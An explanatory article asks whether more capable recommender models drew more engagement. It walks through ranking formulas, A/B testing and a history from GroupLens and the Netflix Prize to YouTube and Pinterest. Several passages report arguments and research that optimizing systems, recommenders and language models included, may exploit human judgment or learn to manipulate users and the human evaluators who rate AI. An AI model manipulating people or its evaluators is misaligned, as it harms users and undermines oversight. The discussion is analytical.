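# Have more capable recommender models extracted more engagement?

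## What it means for a recommender to extract more engagement

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, films or products, for each user of a service. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*; social media companies mostly waited until the 2010s. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) credits Netflix's recommender with about 80% of the 97 billion hours subscribers watched in the first half of 2026.

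Early recommenders used collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behavior of users with similar histories. Matrix factorization refined this by giving every user and item a short list of numbers and multiplying the two lists to predict a preference. Deep neural networks came next, followed by large models that process a user's whole history in order.

Companies judge all of these largely by engagement, the measured use of a service. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to actions on a single item, such as a click, a like or seconds of watching, and uses "retention" for the choice to return to the service. In common usage, "engagement" covers both, plus total time spent, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without its unit.

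People outside the industry care about this history because a broader argument rests on it. In its strong form, the argument is that each generation of recommender has been a stronger optimizer than the last and has drawn more time from the same people, and that nobody has hit a ceiling. The conclusion is that still stronger optimizers may keep finding more potent ways to exploit human judgment, and that these may work as readily on human evaluators, whose ratings train or judge AI systems, as on people scrolling a feed.

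The popular version of the claim is looser. *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (Carrigan, 2023) reports that Harris, a technology critic, describes social media as a "first contact with AI", with a second contact now under way as machines move from curating content to creating it. In an interview reposted in Belshaw's *The death of consensus reality*, Aza Raskin, who hosts a podcast on technology and attention, says that a "very unsophisticated kind of AI" did the damage just by maximizing engagement. That remark counts slightly against the strong form of the claim. If a crude system was enough, the harm came from what the system was maximizing, and the episode is weaker evidence about what extra capability adds.

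### One feed request

Instagram's Explore page, where people browse for new photos and videos, is a well-documented example. Billions of posts are eligible and the page has to load immediately, so the system narrows them down in stages.

The first stage, retrieval, gathers up to 1,500 candidates, according to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* (updated in June 2026). Some retrieval methods are simple rules, such as taking whatever is trending. A more elaborate method uses a "two-tower" network. One neural network turns facts about the user into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and training pushes the two lists close together where the user engaged with the post. Meta computes the posts' lists in advance and, when a request arrives, looks up the ones nearest to the user's (Meta 2023). Because the lists are computed separately, neither tower can use facts about the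 pair, such as how this user has responded to this author's posts before, and those facts are usually the most informative.

A light ranking model then cuts the candidates to 100. Meta trains it to predict which posts a heavier model would rank highest. The heavier model scores those 100 using the pair information, and for each post it estimates the probability that this user will take each of many actions: liking it, saving it, commenting, watching more than 95% of the video, leaving within three seconds, or pressing "Not Interested".

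A weighted sum turns those probabilities into an order:

score = (weight 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight 2 × probability of action 2) + …

X (2026) published the same formula for its For You feed, with fifteen predicted actions and negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports. The formula the company released in 2023, as Twitter, already gave negative feedback a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* counts this in the company's favor.

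Here is the sum for two posts, with invented numbers.

| Action | Weight | Landscape photo | Video with a lurid thumbnail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Like | 5 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "Not interested" | −10 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Score | | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The photo goes first. The video attracts more clicks, but it also annoys more people, and the annoyance carries a heavy weight. (The probabilities are generous. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, by the Knight First Amendment Institute's account, and even on TikTok with little more than 5%.)

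A final step applies rules that aren't included in the score. It can remove potentially harmful posts or keep one author from filling the screen. As the person scrolls, the service logs what it showed and what the person did, and the models train on that log. Meta can train its models this way every hour. Each new version therefore learns mostly from reactions to posts that earlier versions picked. Nearly all the logged reactions are behavior, so a video that someone watched to the end looks the same in the log whether or not they were glad afterwards that they watched it.

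### Better predictions and different objectives

Two parts of the formula can change separately. A more capable model estimates the probabilities more accurately. A different objective changes which actions the model predicts or how much weight each one gets. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's reconstruction of Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula, a model learned the probabilities from data, and staff set the weights by hand.

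The choice of objective can change which item in the table ranks first. If all the weight were on clicks, the same model would rank the lurid video first, by 0.25 to 0.10. With the original weights, an older, weaker model that put the video's chance of a "not interested" at 0.002 instead of 0.02 would give it a score of 0.38 and also rank it first. Better prediction lowers the video's rank under those weights, but with a clicks-only objective it would mostly surface more lurid thumbnails.

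Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time. By the company's account, as relayed by Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Crediting the higher retention to a smarter model would mistake a change of goal for a gain in capability.

Companies rarely release changes to a recommender's capability separately from changes to its objective. Over 60 days in early 2025, Netflix released a bundle of updates that Aridor and colleagues sort into four groups: new model architectures and training procedures, new weights on user actions such as plays and thumbs, special rankers for particular parts of the interface, and fresh input data. The new weights change the objective, while most of the other updates change capability. The published gain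 covers the whole bundle, so it doesn't isolate the effect of greater capability under a fixed objective, which is what the strong argument is about.

### Three numbers for one model

An offline metric scores how well a model predicts user behavior that has already been logged. Engineers can compute it in hours without showing users any new recommendations. To find out whether people use the service more, a company runs an A/B test, which randomly splits live users between two versions and compares the groups. The relative difference in a metric between the groups is called the lift. Total viewing also changes with the season, the catalog and the number of subscribers, but random assignment means these affect both groups alike.

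*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with staff from 15 platforms, found that services with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months. To measure slower or cumulative effects, a company can keep a holdout, a group of users who stay for months on an old version of the recommender or on a feed without personalized ranking. A holdout on last quarter's recommender measures the effect of one quarter's changes, while a holdout on an unranked feed measures the total effect of ranking.

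Suppose a video service builds a new ranking model. On last month's log, its top-ranked video matches the viewer's choice 33% of the time, compared with 30% for the old model. That is a 10% relative gain in an offline metric. In a live test, the new model raises watch time by 0.3%. The service then shows some users videos in random order, and their watch time drops by 16%.

All three numbers are correct and describe the same model. The offline gain shrinks in the live test partly because many viewers would have scrolled to the third video anyway, and partly because the log has no reactions to videos the old model never showed. The 16% is large because it includes the whole effect of ranking, most of which the old model already produced.

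Offline results do not reliably predict live results, and Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, call linking the two a critical challenge. Their method lets a single model serve several test groups, each with a different offline profile. On the German shopping site OTTO, they found offline metrics that tracked clicks and sales, but such a link has to be established separately for each service.

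Aridor and colleagues compared 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days, some on a frozen recommender and some on one that kept receiving updates. The updates raised hours viewed by 0.37%, plays by 0.62%, different titles played by 1.2%, and days with at least one play by 0.21%, so the largest lift was nearly six times the smallest. To examine a larger gap between recommenders, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a statistical model of viewers' choices and simulated replacing the current recommender with older methods. In the simulation, the chance that a subscriber plays something on a given day fell by 4% with matrix factorization, 12% with a plain popularity list and 16% with random picks.

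Over roughly the same weeks and on roughly the same measure, Netflix's recommender raised engagement by 0.21%, 4%, 12% or 16%, depending on what it is compared with. We can't conclude from the 0.21% that recommenders barely matter, or from the 16% that the latest model has much effect. Nor can we get the larger figure by adding up the gains from successive launches, because those gains overlap and can fade.

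### Exploits and self-control

Suppose a test is clean, the objective held still, and a more capable model really did draw more time. It remains open how.

An exploit is an input that gets a favorable response from a person through a weakness in their judgment or self-control rather than by serving what they want. A self-control problem is use beyond what the person would choose in advance or on reflection. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A misleading thumbnail exploits a viewer who clicks, sees the trick and leaves after five seconds, but that viewer may have no problem with overuse. Someone who stays up until three watching a series they love and would recommend has a self-control problem, even though the series didn't trick them into watching.

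A recommender can exploit its users without anyone intending it to. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behavior can mistake irrationalities for values and then optimize for them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which covers recommenders and language models, concludes that without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, people cannot rule out that such systems learn to manipulate users without being told to.

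*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two selves to show why engagement can't establish whether the user benefits. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self still has something to gain from the session with probability q; once it has nothing more to gain, further items are worth nothing to it. Each useful item brings an average value v, and every item, useful or not, takes time that would have been worth W to the user elsewhere.

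If the user comes at all, the average session in this model lasts 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p) items. The first term counts the useful items, and the second counts those that impulse adds after the reflective self is done. With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and no impulse (p = 0), the average session lasts 10 items, and the user's net gain is 10v − 10W = 15 − 10 = 5.

If the service improves its matching, q rises until 14 items are useful, the session runs to 14 items, and the net gain rises to 7. If it ­instead makes its content more compulsive, q stays the same and p rises to 0.8. The session again runs to 14 items, but only 10 are useful, and the net gain falls to 1. An A/B test on session length would show a 40% lift in both cases. Engagement keeps growing with p until p passes about 0.83, when the reflective self expects a loss and stops opening the app, and engagement drops to zero.

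Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, though someone could dispute that for a given evening spent relaxing. They also assume that the platform is trying to maximize users' welfare. It still fails to do so because it mistakes users' behavior for their preferences.

Longer tests help somewhat. The workshop participants in Sigerson and colleagues thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and in a review of 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But changes to content quality are among the places where reversals cluster, and that is roughly where one would expect to find exploits. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, and the terms against clickbait and ad-farm pages mattered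 most. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, so a test of ordinary length would have counted the change as an improvement. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

A reversal like that is good evidence that the early gain wasn't serving people. A lasting gain is much weaker evidence that it was, since people can keep a habit they regret for years. Direct signs of satisfaction can be ambiguous too. In the 60-day Netflix test, subscribers with the updated recommender gave 0.57% more thumbs up, but the share of their plays that received one fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the better recommendations led people to start extra, more marginal titles. They tried to correct for this but could not establish whether the newly played titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

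## Collaborative filtering and the Netflix Prize, 1994 to 2015

Early recommenders learned from people's stated opinions more than from how they spent their time. In 1994 Usenet, a worldwide network of text discussion boards, carried about 100 megabytes of messages a day, and almost everyone complained that too little of it was worth reading. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that asked readers to score articles from 1 to 5 and used the scores to predict what other readers would think of them.

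### Neighborhood methods

GroupLens relies on the assumption that people who agreed about past articles will probably agree about new ones. For each pair of readers, the system computes a correlation between −1 and 1 from the articles both have rated. To predict a reader's score for a new article, it takes the scores others have already given the article and measures how far each one lies from that rater's own average. It weights these differences by each rater's correlation with the reader, averages them, and adds the result to the reader's average.

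Say Ken's average is 3 (the numbers here are invented). Meg, whose correlation with him is 1, scored the article 2 points above her average. Lee, whose correlation with him is −0.5, scored it 1 point below his. The prediction is

3 + (1 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1)) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 4.7

Lee's low score raises the prediction because Lee and Ken tend to disagree.

GroupLens also recorded how long people spent on each article but didn't use this to make its predictions. In a pilot test, four people said the predictions came to match their interests fairly closely after a start-up period. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether they read more.

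Resnick and colleagues also anticipated that offline metrics would be biased if the logs recorded reactions only to articles the old recommender had led people to. To avoid this, they asked participants in their next trial to rate every article in a training set.

Comparing each customer with all the others is slow for a large shop, and by 2003 Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes a faster algorithm that compares products instead. For each product, the algorithm goes through the customers who bought it and records what else they bought. A common way to score each pair of products is the cosine measure. For simple purchase records, this is the number of people who bought both, divided by the square root of the two buyer counts multiplied together. If 100 people bought a tent, 400 bought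 a camping stove and 60 bought both, the similarity is 60 / √(100 × 400) = 0.3. The division stops a best seller from looking similar to everything just because it has many buyers.

Amazon computes this table in advance. The site then only has to look up products similar to those a customer has bought or rated, so the lookup takes no longer as the number of customers grows. Linden and colleagues write that click and purchase rates for the recommendations "vastly exceed" those for banner advertisements and best-seller lists, but they give no figures. They also compare personalized with unpersonalized content, which doesn't show how much the new algorithm gained over older collaborative filtering. They argue for the new method mainly on the grounds that the older one couldn't process Amazon's data without shortcuts that made its recommendations worse.

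### Matrix factorization

Neighborhood methods leave much of a person's history unused. Most work best with 50 or fewer neighbors, according to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009). Matrix factorization uses all of a person's ratings at once. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) sets out a version that describes each film and each user with a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, called factors. One factor might measure how much action a film contains, and the user's matching number would measure how much that person likes action. Training finds whichever factors help to predict the ratings, and some have no meaning that a person could name.

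The prediction formula is

predicted rating = overall average + film bias + user bias + (film factors · user factors)

The film bias is how far the film's ratings tend to be above or below the overall average, and the user bias measures how generous or harsh the user's ratings are in the same way. The dot means multiplying each film factor by the matching user factor and adding the results.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the overall average is 3.7 stars and the model has two factors, action and seriousness. Ana rates slightly harshly (bias −0.3), likes action (1.0) and prefers lighter films (−0.5 for seriousness). Ben has no bias, mildly dislikes action (−0.5) and likes serious films (1.0).

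| Film | Bias | Action | Seriousness | Prediction for Ana | Prediction for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space adventure | +0.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Prison drama | +0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Slapstick comedy | −0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

For Ana and the space adventure, the sum is 3.7 + 0.3 − 0.3 + (0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.4) × (−0.5)) = 4.7. The biases alone would rank the prison drama first for both of them, but the factors change the order for Ana.

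To find these numbers, the system minimizes the following sum over all the ratings it knows, ignoring the blanks:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of the squared factors and biases)

The first part is the squared error. The second, called regularization, is a penalty on large values, weighted by the constant λ. Without this penalty, a model with 50 factors could fit a new user's three ratings exactly by giving that user extreme factors, and then make wild predictions about every other film. The penalty keeps predictions for users with few ratings close to the averages.

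A popular training method, stochastic gradient descent, works through the ratings one at a time. If Ana actually gives the space adventure 4 stars, the error is 4 − 4.7 = −0.7. The system changes each film factor by

step size × (error × Ana's matching factor − λ × film factor)

and adjusts Ana's factors in the same way. With a step size and λ of 0.1, the film's action factor falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and Ana's falls from 1.0 to 0.93. Once the seriousness factors have moved too, the prediction drops to about 4.5, even with the biases unchanged. Millions of such nudges produce the final model.

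### The Netflix Prize

Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-mail company, gave researchers the data to test these methods at scale. On October 2, 2006, it released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films, and offered a million dollars to whoever could predict withheld ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Almost 99% of the possible user-film pairs still had no rating, as Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) report in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*.

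Netflix scored predictions by their root mean squared error, or RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared error. If every prediction were wrong by one star, the RMSE would be 1. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the prize, so contestants had to get down to 0.8572.

The errors below come from Feuerverger and colleagues, except the one for the two-model blend, which comes from Amatriain's *Big & Personal* (2013). The two sources use slightly different sets of held-out ratings, but Netflix drew those sets to be alike.

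| Method | RMSE, in stars |
|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.053 |
| Averages adjusted for both film and user | 0.984 |
| Cinematch | 0.953 |
| A nearest-neighbor model | 0.917 |
| One matrix factorization model | 0.891 |
| Matrix factorization blended with a neural network | 0.88 |
| Winning blend, 2009 | 0.857 |

A blend is a weighted combination of several models' predictions, and it helps because different models make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Bell and colleagues found that factor models were bad at detecting strong links among a few closely related films, such as the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, which neighborhood models handle well. Their entry of October 2007 combined 107 sets of predictions and beat Cinematch by 8.43%, after more than 2,000 hours of work. A single matrix factorization model had already achieved about 6%, and blending it with one neural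 network raised the gain to about 7.5%, so the other hundred or so sets of predictions added about one percentage point.

Reaching 10% took almost two more years and hundreds of models. In July 2009 two teams tied at 0.8567, a 10.06% improvement, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the prize because it had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

The finish was slow partly because people rate inconsistently, and no model can predict the random part of a rating. Amatriain puts the resulting limit on accuracy relatively close to the prize threshold, and Feuerverger and colleagues likewise think a 10% improvement was about the best anyone could do with this data. Recommenders therefore hit a ceiling in predicting star ratings, but we can infer little from it about how much more people might watch.

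### What Netflix did with the results

Netflix never deployed the winning blend, but it did use some of the earlier work. Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explain in *Netflix Recommendations* that the company put the two best models from the 2007 entry into production. These were matrix factorization and a restricted Boltzmann machine (a type of neural network). Netflix's engineers first had to make the models handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and adapt as members added new ones.

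Netflix evaluated some of the final blend's new methods offline and decided that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. Amatriain and Basilico report no live test of the blend, so the episode is only weak evidence that the better model would not have raised viewing. It does show that Netflix, which had paid for the improvement, didn't expect enough from it to run a live test.

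By then the business had also changed, because Netflix had begun streaming in 2007. DVD customers picked films days before watching them, and a star rating was the main sign that a disc had been played. Streaming viewers wanted something to watch immediately and could sample several titles, and Netflix could see which ones they finished.

### From predicting stars to predicting plays

Lower rating error doesn't always produce better recommendations, even if ratings are exactly what the company cares about. Suppose someone would give film A 5 stars and film B 4 stars. One model predicts 4.4 and 4.5, for an RMSE of about 0.55. Another predicts 4.0 and 3.0, for an RMSE of 1, but only the second model ranks film A first. RMSE also counts an error about a film nobody would put on the first screen as heavily as an equal error about the top recommendation.

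The other difficulty is that people don't simply watch whatever they would rate highest. A viewer may sincerely give a long documentary 5 stars and still never start another one on a weekday evening. Amatriain describes popularity as the obvious baseline for predicting what people will play, since the average member is most likely to watch what most others are watching. The problem with popularity is that it gives everyone the same list. A simple remedy combines the two:

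score = weight 1 × popularity + weight 2 × predicted rating + constant

The system can learn the weights from past behavior. Netflix went on to add many other signals, and Amatriain and Basilico describe the aim as ranking highest the titles a member is most likely "to play and enjoy". The predicted star rating, which had been the whole target, became one of many inputs. Netflix later replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs up and down, a change it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

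This change of objective happened alongside the improvements in modeling, so if viewing per member rose during these years, some of the rise could have come from aiming at viewing for the first time. The change also matters for whether the gains served people, because a star rating is a judgment made after watching, which puts it closer to the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model than a play is. Netflix did keep enjoyment in its stated aim, and its revenue depended on members choosing to renew, but its rankings relied increasingly on what people did and less on what they said about it afterwards.

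### What recommendations were worth to Netflix

*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two Netflix executives, gives the fullest account of the results. Netflix then had more than 65 million members, who streamed over 100 million hours a day. A typical member looked at 10 to 20 titles over 60 to 90 seconds before losing interest. Two of every three hours streamed came from titles that members found on the homepage. The recommender as a whole influenced the choice for about 80% of hours, and search accounted for the other 20%.

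The 80% is the share of viewing that people reached through recommendations, not the share that recommendations caused. Suppose people watch 100 hours, 80 of them through recommendations. If they would have spent 70 of those 80 hours watching anyway, by searching for the same show or settling on another one, then recommendations caused 10 hours of viewing. The log would look the same if recommendations had caused all 80. The figure also depends on what counts as a recommendation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt include the algorithm behind the "Continue Watching" row, which helps people return to a series they have already started, whereas Zielnicki and colleagues leave that row out.

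The share has also barely changed since 2012, even though Netflix's models have changed greatly, so it is of little use for measuring what the better models added. Amatriain and Basilico put it at 75% in 2012, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt put it at 80% in 2015, and Aridor and colleagues still give about 80% for 2026, though the definitions may not match exactly. Measuring the gain from better models requires a comparison with an older one. Zielnicki and colleagues simulated a return to matrix factorization and found a 4% drop in engagement.

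Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also compare personalized ranking with popularity using the take-rate, the fraction of recommendations that lead to a play. Titles that rank high for a particular member have a substantially higher take-rate than titles that rank high in overall popularity. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the published graph is rescaled so that its highest value equals 1. Some of the gap may come from placement, if the personalized ranking put its top titles where members were more likely to see them. A higher take-rate also doesn't necessarily mean more viewing, since Netflix found that many changes increased plays in one part of the service by taking them from another.

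Pure personalization wasn't the best policy. In one A/B test, Netflix compared two lists of shows similar to *House of Cards*. The list that relied more on popularity did better than the one that looked more relevant, which included the original British version.

Netflix earned its revenue from monthly subscriptions, so a recommender increased revenue if it persuaded people to stay. Retention was already so high that raising it by even 0.1% took a substantial improvement, and detecting a difference that small could require around 2 million members in each test group. Netflix therefore also tracked hours viewed, which correlated strongly with retention, in A/B tests that typically lasted two to six months. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report several clear wins a year on both measures, which is causal evidence that changes to the recommender increased viewing. However, they don't publish the sizes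 of the wins or separate the effects of stronger models from those of new data and other changes.

They also write that years of work on personalization cut the monthly cancellation rate by several percentage points, and that personalization and recommendations together save "more than $1B per year". They show no calculation for either claim. A single total also can't show whether the gains were steady or came largely from the first personalized system, with later models adding much less.

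## Deep networks and models of viewing history, 2015 to 2022

Matrix factorization uses a table of who rated or played what, which has no obvious place for a user's latest search, their device or the hour of the day. A deep neural network can take all of these as inputs. It passes them through layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually replaces the negative sums with zero. This replacement lets the network learn combinations, such as a household's taste for cartoons only on weekday afternoons. A plain weighted sum would have to add the same amount for cartoons at every hour.

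### YouTube's two networks

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system with two deep networks, one for retrieval and one for ranking.

The first network treats recommendation as a classification problem with millions of classes, one per video. Every video has a list of numbers, 256 of them in the published experiments. The network averages the lists of up to 50 videos the user watched recently, does the same for words from up to 50 recent searches, and adds facts such as the user's region, device and age. Its layers turn all this into a list of numbers for the user. The probability that the user's next watch is video *i* is then

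e^(user · video *i*) / (the sum of e^(user · video *j*) over every video *j*)

In a catalog of three videos whose products with the user's list are 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives 67%, 24% and 9%. With millions of videos the sum takes too long to compute for every training example, so training uses a sample of the videos the user didn't watch and reweights them to correct for the sampling. The system skips the sum when it serves a live request, because it only needs the videos with the largest products.

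The last step is still the multiplication from matrix factorization, but the network computes the user's numbers afresh from recent behavior. They therefore change each time the user watches something, and someone who joined an hour ago already gets usable recommendations.

Some of the improvement came from training choices that have little to do with depth. A model trained on past logs tends to favor older videos, so YouTube gave the network the age of each training example as an input and set it to zero for live requests, to get predictions for the present moment. The network also did better when trained to predict a user's next watch rather than one withheld at random from the history, according to del Río's (2016) lecture slides on the paper. Withholding a random watch leaves later watches in the input, which can make the prediction too easy, as when the model has to predict episode three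 of a series and the input includes episode four.

The second network scores the few hundred videos that remain. Like Instagram's heavier model, it can use facts about the user and the video together, such as how many videos from this channel the user has watched and how long ago they last watched something on the topic. It ranks the videos by expected watch time per impression (one showing of a video's thumbnail).

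Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click, that is, the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. Covington and colleagues changed the weights on the training examples. An impression without a click counts once, and an impression with a click counts as many times as the number of seconds watched. If a video has N impressions and k clicks, and T is the watch time after each click, the model learns the odds

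(sum of T) / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns this into

(average watch time per impression) / (1 − click rate)

On most pages few impressions lead to a click, so the denominator is close to 1 and the odds are close to the average watch time. Here are two videos with 1,000 impressions each, again with invented numbers.

| | Clicks | Average watch after a click | Odds of a click | Weighted odds | Actual seconds per impression |
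|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson | 20 | 300 seconds | 0.020 | 6.12 | 6.00 |
| Video with a shocking thumbnail | 50 | 60 seconds | 0.053 | 3.16 | 3.00 |

A click model ranks the shocking thumbnail first and the weighted model ranks the lesson first. (The shortcut breaks down where people start most of what they see. At a click rate of 50%, the weighted odds are double the true watch time.)

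The weighted version did much better than click prediction on a metric that counts watch time, as expected, because click prediction was trained for a different goal. YouTube had been ranking by watch time since 2012, before it introduced the deep network, so the effect of changing the goal shouldn't count toward the network's gains.

A test by Covington and colleagues better shows what depth itself contributed. They varied the number of hidden layers (those between input and output) and compared the model's scores for pairs of videos shown on the same page, one clicked and one not. When the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. Random guessing would mispredict about 50% of watch time.

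| Hidden layers | Share of watch time mispredicted |
|---|---|
| None | 41.6% |
| One, with 1,024 units | 35.8% |
| Two, with 1,024 and 512 units | 34.7% |
| Three, with 1,024, 512 and 256 units | 34.6% |

With the inputs and the training data held fixed, the first layer removed 5.8 percentage points of error, the second 1.1 and the third 0.1. Each layer also added to the computing time for every request. No model could probably remove all of the remaining error, because people are inconsistent, which also limited how accurately models could predict star ratings.

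All of this evidence is offline. Covington and colleagues describe "dramatic performance improvements" from deep learning, and their candidate generation network outperformed YouTube's earlier matrix factorization model, but they don't report any increase in total watch time from the new system.

### A ranker with several objectives

Three years later, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) reported live figures for YouTube. It describes a ranker that predicts both engagement (clicks and watch time) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and ratings). The ranker combines these predictions by weighted multiplication, with weights that staff tune by hand.

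One network can make all these predictions from shared layers, but then the predictions compete. What helps the layers to anticipate clicks may get in the way of anticipating likes. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the shared layers with a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks that all read the same input. For each kind of behavior, a separate gate decides how much to rely on each expert:

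input for prediction *k* = (gate weight 1 × expert 1) + (gate weight 2 × expert 2) + …

The gate weights add up to 1 and depend on the user and the video. For example, the click gate might put 70% of its weight on the first expert, while the like gate puts 80% on the third. On YouTube, the gates for satisfaction predictions tended to concentrate their weight on a few experts.

The live test compared four versions.

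| Model | Multiplications in the model | Time spent watching recommended videos | Satisfaction in user surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

This comparison comes close to testing the strong argument. The versions predicted the same kinds of behavior on the same service, so they should differ mostly in capability. Time spent on recommended videos rose 0.1% with a model about 65% larger, 0.2% with a better design at the original size, and 0.45% with both. Greater capability therefore raised engagement, but by less than half a percent, and even that may be an overestimate. If staff retuned the objective's weights for each version, some of the gain came from that change. And because the metric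 covers only recommended videos, some of the extra minutes may have replaced viewing that began with a search.

Satisfaction rose in every version too. If the better models had worked mainly by finding more compulsive videos, we would expect viewing to rise while survey scores stayed flat or fell. The surveys are only a partial check, because people can rate videos highly and still have a self-control problem. The objective also included satisfaction, so we can infer little about what the same experts would have done with watch time as their only target.

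A much simpler change brought a comparable gain. People click on videos partly because they are at the top of a list, so a model trained on clicks overrates the videos that its predecessor put there. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that estimates the effect of position and device. During training, the system adds this estimate to the main prediction, so the main network doesn't have to account for clicks that position already explains. For live requests, the system treats the position as missing. This raised engagement by 0.24%, slightly more than the four experts did. Feeding the position directly into the main network, a common shortcut, changed engagement by −0.07%. The side network's advantage came from correcting for how the log was produced, not from stronger optimization.

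Zhao and colleagues were wary of complexity in general because offline and live results often disagreed, slow models could lower satisfaction by making people wait, and designs borrowed from language or vision research tended to improve one objective while hurting others. Gilmer, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, found that as YouTube's ranking models grew, their errors became more likely to rise during training instead of falling.

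### What the order of actions adds

Averaging a watch history discards its order. Someone who watched three crime dramas and then four cartoons has the same average as someone who watched the cartoons first, although in the first case a child has probably started watching.

A sequential model reads the actions in order and predicts what comes next. The first deep versions, from around 2015, were recurrent neural networks, which keep a running summary of the user and update it after each action:

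new summary = f(old summary, latest action)

The model keeps only what fits in that summary, so information about an early action can fade even if it later becomes relevant. Self-attention, the mechanism in the transformer networks behind modern language models, avoids this by giving the model direct access to the whole history. For each action, it computes a score for every earlier one, turns the scores into weights with the same exponential formula that YouTube used for videos, and takes a weighted average of the vectors that represent those earlier actions.

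Suppose a shopper looks at a tent, then a novel, then a camping stove. When the shopper reaches the stove, a trained model might score the tent 1.5, the novel −1 and the stove itself 0.5. These scores convert to weights of 69%, 6% and 25%, so the prediction draws mostly on the tent and the stove, and the model may suggest a sleeping bag. A weighted average alone would ignore the order of the items, so these models also add a code for each action's position in the sequence.

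Two of the best-known designs differ in how they learn. SASRec (2018) predicts the next item at every point in the history, using a mask to hide later items. BERT4Rec (2019) hides random items and predicts them from the items on both sides. To make a live recommendation, it adds a hidden item at the end of the history and predicts that. The second method creates more training examples from each history, but its training task differs slightly from predicting the next item.

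How much the order of a viewing history matters depends on the service. In *Deep learning for recommender systems*, an account of Netflix's experience, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021) observe that a series of videos contains less sequential information than a series of words, apart from sequels and episodes. Long-term taste in films is fairly stable, so treating the history as an unordered set was good enough for some parts of the Netflix homepage, while other parts clearly benefited from sequence models. Order is most useful in online shops that can't identify a returning visitor, where the recommender has only the few items viewed in the current session.

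In one of Netflix's sequential models, replacing coarse time categories, such as day or week, with exact timestamps improved an offline ranking metric by more than 30 percentage points. The gain came from a change to the input, but Steck and colleagues count it in favor of deep learning because simpler models have trouble using a raw timestamp.

Pinterest, where people collect images and links called Pins, put a transformer into production in the fall of 2021. *PinnerFormer* (Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which runs once a day to avoid recomputing after each of the tens or hundreds of actions a user might take. It turns the user's most recent actions into one list of numbers, which dozens of other ranking models can use as an input.

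A list computed overnight is out of date by the afternoon, especially if the model was designed to predict the user's next action. Pancha and colleagues therefore trained their model to predict, from points throughout the user's history, a positive action chosen at random from the following weeks. They evaluated it on the next 14 days. The new target nearly halved the gap in offline performance between a model that runs daily and one that runs in real time. Hiding later actions from the model during training also helped substantially.

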